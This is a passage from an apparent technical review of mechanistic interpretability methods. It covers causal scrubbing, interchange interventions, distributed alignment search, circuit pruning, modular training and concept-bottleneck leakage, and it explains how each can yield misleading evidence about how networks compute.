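This network is no better than guessing, but the problem can also affect networks that are. Consider a program that should add three digits and a final number that is either −1 or 1, but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. A researcher wrongly claims that it ignores the final number. Swapping that number between inputs leaves the error at 2 half the time. A quarter of the time, the swap replaces 1 with −1 and corrects the answer, and a quarter of the time it replaces −1 with 1 and raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, well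 below the 6 that the program would get if its answers were shuffled. Both examples require a network that makes mistakes, because swaps cannot reduce the error of a perfect one.

A different score can reveal the problem. In the second example, squared error would rise from 4 to 6, and the absolute change in error, computed separately for each input, would average 1 instead of 0. In the example with two bits, only the second of these scores would reveal the problem.

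Researchers can also look for the worst permitted swaps instead of drawing swaps at random. Always swapping in a final number of 1 would raise the program's average error from 2 to 3. Redwood Research proposed a related test in which an adversary makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way affects the result most. Bushnaq and colleagues apply much the same idea to weights, using adversarial masks. However, the worst case may be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

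Cancellation can also hide omissions from an account of a network. A network may have one mechanism that favours a certain answer and another that suppresses that answer where it would be wrong. On a dataset where the answer is always right, the second mechanism only hurts performance. Leaving it out makes the decomposed model look better, which can offset the loss from also leaving out a useful mechanism.

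### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tries to leave the answer alone. In an interchange intervention, researchers deliberately change one variable and check whether the answer changes as their algorithm predicts. They need two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but set the chosen variable to its value on the source. Note the output.
2. Run the network on the base, but set the matching activation to its value on the source. Note the output.
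3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

To test the parity account, a researcher could use "3 and 4" as the base and "6 and 3" as the source, with a variable for whether the first number is odd. The source sets this variable to "even", and the second number in the base is also even, so the algorithm outputs "even". If the researcher matches the variable to the activation that carries the first digit, the network computes 6 + 4 = 10 and outputs "even", as predicted. If she matches it to the activation that carries the sum, the network receives the source's sum, 9, and outputs "odd", so the test fails.

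Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the two outputs agree, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it:

accuracy = pairs with matching outputs after the swap / all pairs tested

When there are two equally common outputs, chance is about 50%. Like top-1 agreement, the score ignores probabilities.

These tests belong to the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. The algorithm may leave out detail, so the parity account is a legitimate abstraction of the adding network on pairs of digits, but it does not imply that the network computes two separate bits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement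 under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that early users of these tests had to guess which matches between variables and activations to test, and could miss a real mechanism if they guessed wrong. Networks also often spread a variable over many neurons, so there may be no single right activation to swap.

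Distributed alignment search addresses both problems by learning a map from activations to new coordinates. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the usual version rotates the activations of both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. Suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two activations. The base has activations (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2, and the source has (5, 3), with a sum of 8. Changing the base's sum to 8 while keeping its difference at −2 produces (3, 5), and the network continues its computation with these values.

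Training leaves the network's weights frozen but adjusts the map so that the network produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The score depends on those same outputs, so a powerful enough map could produce a high score by itself.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen for almost any network. Their theorem allows any map that researchers can reverse exactly, including maps far more complicated than a rotation. It states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some such map gives perfect agreement on every swap whose values come from real inputs. The assumptions are as follows:

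- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This holds for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
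- The network solves the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for the networks people study. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that some networks break the second or third assumption.

The adding network shows how the construction works, at a layer where it still holds both digits. Take an absurd algorithm with a variable v that records whether the first digit is greater than 5. The algorithm answers correctly as long as v has its normal value, but gives the opposite answer whenever an intervention changes v. Nothing in the network resembles this, yet a suitable map exists:

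1. Translate each of the 100 pairs of digits into two code numbers, chosen so that either code alone identifies the whole pair. Let the first code stand for v.
2. A swap combines the first code of one pair with the second code of another. There are 9,900 such mixtures, and each one reveals both pairs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer.
3. Translate each mixture back into activations that no real input produces but that make the network give that answer.

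With "3 and 4" as the base and "8 and 2" as the source, v changes from "no" to "yes", so the algorithm answers "even" instead of "odd". The map can turn this mixture into the activations 2.4 and 3.6, which the network adds to get 6 and reports as even. Another mixture that requires "even" could become 2.41 and 3.59, and there are always more pairs available for other mixtures. The network only converts a sum into an answer, while the map supplies the algorithm's behaviour, effectively using a lookup table.

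### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly complex maps to test this. One task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Their algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the names.

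They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. The untrained models cannot do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption, and the match cannot reflect a learned algorithm. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them.

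The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, so its score didn't indicate when the ability appeared. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

A smaller experiment used a network that compares two pairs of items and outputs true when both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was near its maximum in every layer, so the test no longer indicated where the comparisons were held. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network was untrained.

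However, an algorithm that only copied the first item into a variable scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the network's activations did seem to contain the item. A high score is therefore harder to achieve in practice than the theorem suggests, but the results with untrained models still show that it can be meaningless.

### Testing the map on new names

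One answer to the theorem is to test the map on new data, because a lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. The perfect scores already came from held-out examples, but those examples used names that had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed to generalise and accuracy was low. This suggests that researchers should test on content that is absent from training, such as new names, because new combinations of familiar content are too easy.

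The result offers a practical safeguard, but it comes from one additional experiment. Sutter and colleagues also say they do not yet understand why their maps generalised to ordinary held-out examples, given that the proof relies on something like extreme overfitting.

### Restricting the map

The other obvious answer is to allow only simple maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does by restricting its experiments to linear maps. The construction behind the theorem requires a highly irregular map, and a rotation cannot encode a table of 9,900 mixtures.

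This makes the result depend on how networks store information. A linear map is appropriate if a network represents each variable along straight directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map might lead a researcher to wrongly reject an algorithm that the network uses, while a more flexible map might fit an algorithm that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two. Their results with the largest Pythia model inclined them towards linear maps, but they could not justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task.

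Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also make a model appear to have a mechanism it lacks. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything, but a linear map can still make gender appear to determine the verb.

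The arithmetic is simple if the neuron has a value of −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a separate number direction has a value of −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The map combines the two into a sum and a difference:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
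| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both subjects are singular, but the swap moves the number direction from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model now outputs "are". The map has carried a signal from the inert neuron into a direction the model uses for something else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Trained language models don't have such a useless neuron, but they often have directions that distinguish inputs without driving the behaviour under study. Distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

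Researchers disagree about how much this kind of result matters. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion involving directions that are dormant on ordinary inputs, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions does not necessarily make an intervention flawed. The new examples are harder to dismiss in this way, because the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and the map connects that direction to an unrelated concept.

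Testing on new words might not catch a parasite feature either. In the example with the extra neuron, the neuron records gender for every subject, so the same swap would work for nouns outside the map's training examples. Held-out data can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but this map relies on a regular pattern in the activations that the model does not use to choose the verb.

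## Tests that prune the network to a small circuit

Pruning doesn't require researchers to start with an account of how the network works, as tests that swap activations do. They choose a task, use an optimiser to remove as much of the network as possible without ruining performance on that task, and then try to work out what the remaining circuit does. The circuit keeps the target model's weights, but the optimiser selects parts that work well together, so the circuit may solve the task in a way that the target model doesn't.

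### How an optimiser chooses the parts

The optimiser has one adjustable number, τ, for each part, which may be a neuron, an attention channel or a single connection. The part's mask is

m = 1 if τ > 0, otherwise 0

In the version with mean ablation, the rest of the network then receives

m × activation + (1 − m) × average activation

from that part. The optimiser looks for the masks that minimise

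task loss + λ × number of parts kept

If λ is 0.001, for example, keeping a neuron is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.001. Optimisers normally follow slopes, but the step from 0 to 1 is flat on both sides of the jump, so a small change in τ usually doesn't change the loss. Researchers therefore substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

The finished mask is the same for every input, so unlike the masks on rank-one weight pieces, it cannot give the network information about a particular sentence. It can still contain a lot of information about the task, because searching for it is a form of training. Like ordinary training, the search takes gradient steps that reduce a loss on examples of the task, although it can only keep each part or replace that part with a constant, while ordinary training can give each weight any value. The search also chooses from a very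 large number of possible circuits. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) used 74,160 masks for each circuit in a vision transformer, which allows 2^74,160 different circuits.

### Working classifiers in random networks

Two older studies showed that masks alone can make an untrained network classify images. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues found masks that let an untrained network classify handwritten digits with 86% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. Optimising the masks directly raised the accuracy further. A year later, Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of a large random network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories as accurately as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way.

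A small calculation suggests why this is possible. Suppose a unit needs to receive a signal with a weight of 0.62, but the network has only 20 parallel connections carrying that signal, with random weights between −1 and 1. There are 1,048,576 ways to choose which connections to keep. The sums of the kept weights cover a range of about 10, so neighbouring sums are about 0.00001 apart on average, and some choice will almost certainly come very close to 0.62.

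A random network has no mechanism for recognising digits, so the choice of mask must have created one. A trained network does have one, and the optimiser may find it, but residual performance alone can't show whether it did. Small circuits are better evidence than large ones because they leave the optimiser less freedom, although there are still more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 parts from 10,000.

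### Transformers trained with few weights

In a dense network, where nearly every weight is nonzero, pruning often leaves a circuit too large to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI therefore trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of their weights at zero. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

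The team then pruned each model on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

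The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark, then copies its kind to the end of the string.

Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient. The team also tested whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit, and performance fell severely. The full model therefore uses at least part of the circuit, but it may use it for a different job. The team had better evidence for one task, closing nested lists. The circuit for this task averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes.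 The unpruned model did make these mistakes.

### Bridges to an existing model

All these circuits come from models trained to be sparse, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. To study an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, small modules that translate one model's activations into the other's. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. The training penalised inaccurate translations. It also penalised runs that crossed between the models if their output differed from the dense model's, as in the mixed runs that Hu and colleagues used with transcoders.

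In one test, the dense model received a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to indicate a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

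The team calls these results preliminary. They are evidence that the dense model responds to information about quotation marks roughly where the bridge identifies it, but weaker evidence that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit, because the sparse model is a trained substitute for the dense one and the bridge is a learned map.

### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

In February 2026, a researcher on a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The OpenAI team had mainly measured a circuit's size by counting its connections, but a sparse model has fewer connections everywhere. The researcher counted nodes instead, and sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but the researcher found four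 reasons to doubt that they described what the models were doing.

Pruning could solve a task that the model had never learned. The original task was to continue prompts such as "when Leo laughed," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The model presumably already distinguished male from female names, so the optimiser only had to route that information to the wrong words. The need for three times as many nodes is somewhat reassuring, but someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its low loss might have accepted it as faithful to the model.

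A circuit could also omit an important step. On the ordinary pronoun task, the full model had an attention head that attended strongly to the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the optimiser had kept only channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

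Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another seemed to signal whether a sentence was a question in the circuit, but its value at the end of a sentence in the full model did not predict this. Labels based on the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for these nodes in the full model.

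Finally, circuits could follow a different rule from the model's. In prompts such as "when Leo waited, Mia called", the next word should be a pronoun that matches the first name. The researcher pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, where two rules give the same answer:

| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | Rule: match the first name | Rule: use the opposite of the second name |
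| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | Female | him | him | him |
| Female | Male | her | her | her |
| Male | Male | him | him | her |
| Female | Female | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it could not have relied mainly on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same. A researcher could not have told which rule a circuit used from its size or its loss on the pruning data.

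### How far the criticism reaches

These results do not apply directly to the OpenAI team's own circuits. The team used mean ablation, whereas the replication used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it would have required around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The 100 runs also shared settings tuned for each model and task, so they may not amount to 100 independent tests.

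One commenter had seen similar problems when pruning the parts produced by parameter decomposition, and thought they arose because the effects of the removed parts cancel out. The commenter recommended removing random or adversarially chosen subsets, as VPD does.

Another commenter objected to drawing conclusions from random networks. They argued that someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but this doesn't mean we can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose by examining it. The analogy is fair, since a trained network may well contain the circuit the optimiser finds, but the search could have succeeded even if it didn't.

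The replication's author blamed the pruning method and left open whether sparse training itself is promising. Some later evidence favours it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied one weight at a time, so cancellation among many removed parts could not explain its results. For each weight, a language model proposed short rules for when the weight matters. The researchers removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the best rule applied, and checked whether this undid most of the damage. They also checked that restoring it only where the rule did not apply failed to undo most of the damage.

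On new text, rules passed reliably for about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in the OpenAI team's sparse model and 10% in the replication's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, although most still fail the test. The study did not examine whether pruned circuits are faithful.

### Training masks on the model's own decisions

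The OpenAI team and the replication both trained masks to produce correct answers. Zhang tested a similar approach on a vision transformer and found that masks could also learn a false rule. Zhang trained them to make images of one class activate the output for an unrelated class. The masks achieved 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the model's nodes. With random labels, which left no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%. The masks had therefore learned a rule that applied to new images, so testing on held-out data of the same kind would not show that the circuit was false.

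Zhang addressed this by training each circuit to reproduce the full model's decision about whether an image belongs to the class, even when that decision is wrong, so that circuits are not rewarded for being more accurate than the model. In one heavily pruned model, circuits trained on the labels had separated their classes with 90.4% accuracy, while the model itself had an accuracy of only 82.6%. A test based on accuracy alone would have rated these circuits as excellent. The problem is relevant to studies such as *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which judges the faithfulness of circuits in vision transformers by their classification accuracy.

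Another problem comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters the next layer. Suppose the stream has a value of 10 in the direction of the right answer and 100 in an unrelated direction. Scaling the pair to length 1 leaves about 0.10 for the right answer. If pruning reduces the values to 1 and 2, the same scaling leaves about 0.45. Pruning has cut the signal for the right answer to a tenth of its original size, but after normalisation it is more than four times as large as in the full model. A few nodes can therefore do what took many in the full model.

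Zhang measured this by fixing the scaling at the full model's values. Circuits trained on labels then lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the dense model. In the February replication, circuits also had to be much larger once the scaling was fixed. On the task with two names, fixing the scaling made circuits generalise better to names of the same gender in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so it did not solve the problem of false rules.

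Zhang's circuits passed a more demanding test when the target was the model's own decisions and there was a limit on how much normalisation could amplify. The experiment removed 70% of the dense model's weights with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. It then restored only the removed weights that belonged to a class's circuit, a few per cent of the model. Across 100 classes, this undid 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the circuit's weights were restored.

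A stricter comparison restored weights outside the circuit that came from the same layers and had similar Wanda rankings. This undid only 8% of the damage, while restoring the circuit undid 94%. The optimiser found the circuits without using any information about this damage, so the result is good evidence that they contain weights the original model depends on for each class. It does not show how those weights produce the answer. The circuits were also not unique, since two runs with the same image order found circuits of similar size that shared roughly 80% of their nodes.

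### Splitting a classifier into one module per class

Researchers can also use masks to divide a network into several modules. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, each module is a pruned copy of a classifier and produces a score for one class. The class with the highest score becomes the answer.

Two models can agree on most inputs, which are easy to classify, but draw the line between classes in different places. The paper therefore uses only the 20% of inputs on which the target model's two highest logits are closest together. The modules may disagree with the target model on at most 10% of these, after an allowance for sampling error. Each module must also leave out at least 30% of the network's units, and no two modules may overlap by more than 50%, where

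overlap = units that both modules use / units that at least one of them uses

The table shows results for BERT-small, a language transformer, on DBPedia (14 text categories) and AG News (four categories). It includes two versions of Wanda, one that removes single weights and one that removes whole units.

| Method and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
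| Learned masks, DBPedia | 5.2% | 36.3% | Yes |
| Learned masks, AG News | 21.3% | 39.5% | No |
| Learned masks that start from the size of the weights, DBPedia | 12.7% | 92.2% | No |
| Wanda on single weights, DBPedia | 0.97% | 99.4% | No |
| Wanda on whole units, DBPedia | 38.0% | 98.9% | No |

Applying Wanda to single weights produced a decomposition that disagreed with the target model on fewer than 1% of the difficult inputs, but only because its 14 modules were nearly the same network. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have preferred it to the learned masks, even though it was the least modular decomposition in the table.

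The paper's abstract says that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries under decomposition" while vision models often fail. The evidence for language comes from two tasks with the same small model, where learned masks succeeded on DBPedia but failed on AG News. They also failed on both vision models tested, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, using a single set of images. The researchers suggest that vision models share more information across classes than language models do, but acknowledge that they don't know why AG News failed, since it differs from DBPedia in subject, vocabulary and number of classes. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the vision models failed because they process images.

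The success on DBPedia also has limits. Each module kept half of its units, and two modules that kept random halves would overlap by about a third (0.25/0.75). The largest overlap, 36.3%, is close to that, so the modules are not copies of each other, but this doesn't show that they divide the work in a meaningful way. Their individual accuracy varied greatly. Near the boundary, the worst module disagreed with the target model's decision about its class 50.7% of the time, although the combined answer was much better because other modules' scores could make up for its errors.

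### When other parts take over

Parts of a single network can also make up for each other. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often changed its output in a way that partly restored the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. The weights stay the same, but the later layer responds differently because its input has changed. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found similar repair across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and came partly from the final normalisation step.

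Compensation can make both tests of a circuit give the wrong result. In the earlier example, a backup part, B, takes over only when the main part, M, is missing. The optimiser could remove M and keep B, because B alone gives the right answer. The circuit would then be sufficient even though the target model normally uses M. This circuit would fail the necessity test, as it should, because removing B from the intact network changes nothing. But the correct circuit, which keeps M, would also fail, because B would take over once M was removed.

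Researchers can detect such a pair only by removing both parts together, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. Most tests of necessity remove a whole circuit at once, which exposes backups inside the circuit but not those outside it.

### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

When researchers prune a network permanently and then train it further, the surviving weights can adapt to the loss of the others. Zhang concluded in the first version of the study that pruning "redistributes computation rather than isolating simpler functional modules". Circuits in a vision transformer with 70% of its weights pruned had about 2.5 times fewer connections than circuits in the dense model, but no fewer active nodes.

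A later version of the paper makes the comparison more carefully. At equal fidelity, class circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in models that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights. The pruned models' circuits had fewer connections mainly because pruning had removed connections throughout the network. These small differences in circuit size depend on how the researchers extract the circuits. Without the limit on normalisation, circuits in the pruned models looked slightly smaller than in the dense one, though this could have been due to chance. When all training images of the class came first, the circuits of one heavily pruned model appeared to be 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled.

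The later version also finds no direct evidence that information about each class had spread over more neurons. In the early layers, a simple classifier that used the eight most informative neurons scored 0.880 after 70% pruning and 0.884 in a dense model with the same extra training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finding that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller is therefore better supported than the original explanation that it redistributes computation.

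Another possibility is that pruning removes spare capacity. When Zhang mean-ablated a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept 1% or 2%. If a network depends on almost every node, an optimiser can remove few of them without losing accuracy. But fragility can't fully explain circuit size, because two pruned models that kept the same accuracy in this test had circuits of different sizes.

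## Networks trained to compute through modules

Pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged. In other experiments, researchers impose modules on a network and train the weights to suit them. Good performance then shows that a network made of these modules can do the task, but not that the original network did it this way, because training changed the weights.

The parity account from the first section illustrates the difference. A researcher could train a new network in which two modules each receive one digit and pass on a single bit. The new network could classify all 100 pairs correctly, since the answer depends only on those two bits. The original network would still add the digits.

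Starting training from the original weights doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a researcher cuts the connections between the proposed modules, sees accuracy fall from 95% to 60%, and then trains the network until accuracy returns to 95%. The 60% is better evidence about the original network, because the recovery measures how well the network can adapt. Stanford AI Lab makes a similar distinction between analysing a network that researchers cannot change and training one to have the structure they hope to see.

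### Training for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained networks to divide into clusters of neurons that barely interact, so that researchers could study each cluster alone. They measured the division in a layer with

clusterability = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

If the squared weights inside clusters add up to 60 and those between clusters add up to 40, clusterability is 0.6. Dividing the neurons at random into k equal clusters gives a clusterability of about 1/k.

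Ordinary trained networks scored close to chance. In an image classifier, an algorithm that searched for good clusters reached about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Older results were more encouraging. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruned networks were often more clusterable than all 320 versions with shuffled weights, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks were often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. These findings are compatible with the near-chance scores, because the 2020 paper also described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

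To make networks more modular, Golechha and colleagues minimised

prediction loss − λ × clusterability

where λ sets how much clusterability counts. The effect on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was dramatic:

| Number of clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After two passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

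With four clusters, connections between clusters held 76% of the total squared weight before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. The fine-tuned network is therefore poor evidence of how the original was organised.

The researchers also tried choosing clusters of weights that changed together during training. These clusters gave a slightly better starting point than arbitrary ones, but the advantage disappeared with further training, so the researchers divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. If arbitrary blocks can become modules as easily as groups found in the network, successful training is not evidence that the groups were modules to begin with.

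Golechha and colleagues say that performance did not fall on the tasks they studied, but they give no table of accuracy with and without the clusterability term. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113) while its components became almost completely clustered. The modular image classifier was more than 95% accurate on every class. That is surprisingly high for such a small network and may have been measured on training images. In GPT-2, they raised each layer's clusterability only until performance began to suffer. In every layer except the first, the MLP's output matrix reached this limit at a lower clusterability than its input matrix.

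The image classifier's four clusters seemed to specialise. One could recognise deer with the other three switched off, and accuracy on deer collapsed without it. Another cluster played the same role for trucks. This evidence needs a comparison with an ordinary network divided into the same blocks, because any quarter of a classifier's neurons probably matters more for some classes than for others.

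Circuits for single classes also had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the modular classifier. But training had already pushed most of the modular classifier's weights between clusters towards zero, so pruning had fewer weights to keep, as in Zhang's pruned vision transformers.

The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret because the main text and an appendix describe them differently. According to the main text, the modular version needs only one or two of its four clusters for most predictions, but the appendix defines this number as the count of clusters that fail to make the prediction on their own. A count of one therefore means that any of the other three would have been enough. On that reading, the clusters are largely interchangeable rather than specialised. They also divide only the MLP layers, so switching off all four would show how many predictions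 the rest of the network can make without them.

The transformer that learned modular addition offers better evidence about mechanism because its internals can be compared with those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. Its embeddings had a pattern of frequencies very similar to the one other researchers had found in the ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues infer that both networks learned the same algorithm, although the comparison covers only part of the computation.

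### Rewarding a network for passing interchange tests

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned interchange interventions from a test into a training method, interchange intervention training:

1. Choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to particular neurons.
2. Run the network on a base input, with the neurons for one variable set to their values on a source input.
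3. Work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and train the network to output that.

Distributed alignment search keeps the network fixed and learns where a variable is. Interchange intervention training fixes the variable's location and changes the network.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both its inputs, x and y, are 1. It computes

A = 0.45x + 0.05y

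B = 0.05x + 0.5y

and outputs "true" if A + B is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm treats A as a record of x and B as a record of y. To test it, take the base (1, 0) and copy in the value of B from the source (0, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs "true", but the network has 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". On the ordinary input (1, 1), the sum passes 1 only because each unit also receives a little of the other input.

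Six of the 32 possible swaps failed, so interchange intervention accuracy was 81.25%. A single training step on the swap above raised it to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers. The algorithm correctly describes the network only after that step.

In the next, harder task, each image contained four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

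| Training method | Accuracy on test images | Interchange accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping quarters of existing ones | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The benefit depended on swaps that moved a digit's activations from one position to another. Such swaps train the network on digits in positions that the training images left out, so the gain in accuracy may come from this additional training. Adding extra images raised accuracy nearly as much without any interchange training, which supports this explanation.

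In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues found that two networks with equally good answers differed greatly in whether they followed the proposed algorithm. They trained the language model BERT to label the logical relation between two sentences. Training with extra examples made by swapping phrases produced nearly perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%, provided that the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later.

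Passing the tests is evidence about the trained network. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers also fix the neurons for each variable in advance, which rules out the problem in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where a learned map supplied the algorithm's behaviour. But researchers can usually test only a sample of pairs. They also swapped one variable at a time, so success does not guarantee the right answer when several change together. The training does not always work, either. On a navigation task, the best version gave the predicted output on only about 12% of swaps with unfamiliar directions and 8% of those with unfamiliar lengths.

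### How 0.62 and 0.58 can name a species

A concept bottleneck model must describe its input in named concepts before it decides. One part, the encoder, looks at a photograph of a bird and gives a score between 0 and 1 to concepts such as "black wings". Another part, the head, receives only the scores and names the species. Researchers often train both together to minimise

λ × concept loss + task loss

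The design is meant to explain every answer and to let an expert correct a wrong concept. Leakage defeats both purposes because the concept scores then carry information that their names don't describe.

Suppose a network has to distinguish two species that are equally common and both have black wings, and "black wings" is its only concept. A head that knew only the true concept would be right half the time. But the encoder can learn to output 0.62 for the first species and 0.58 for the second. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. A head that computes

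200 × (score − 0.60)

gets a logit of 4 for the first species and −4 for the second, and so gives the right one a probability of 98%.

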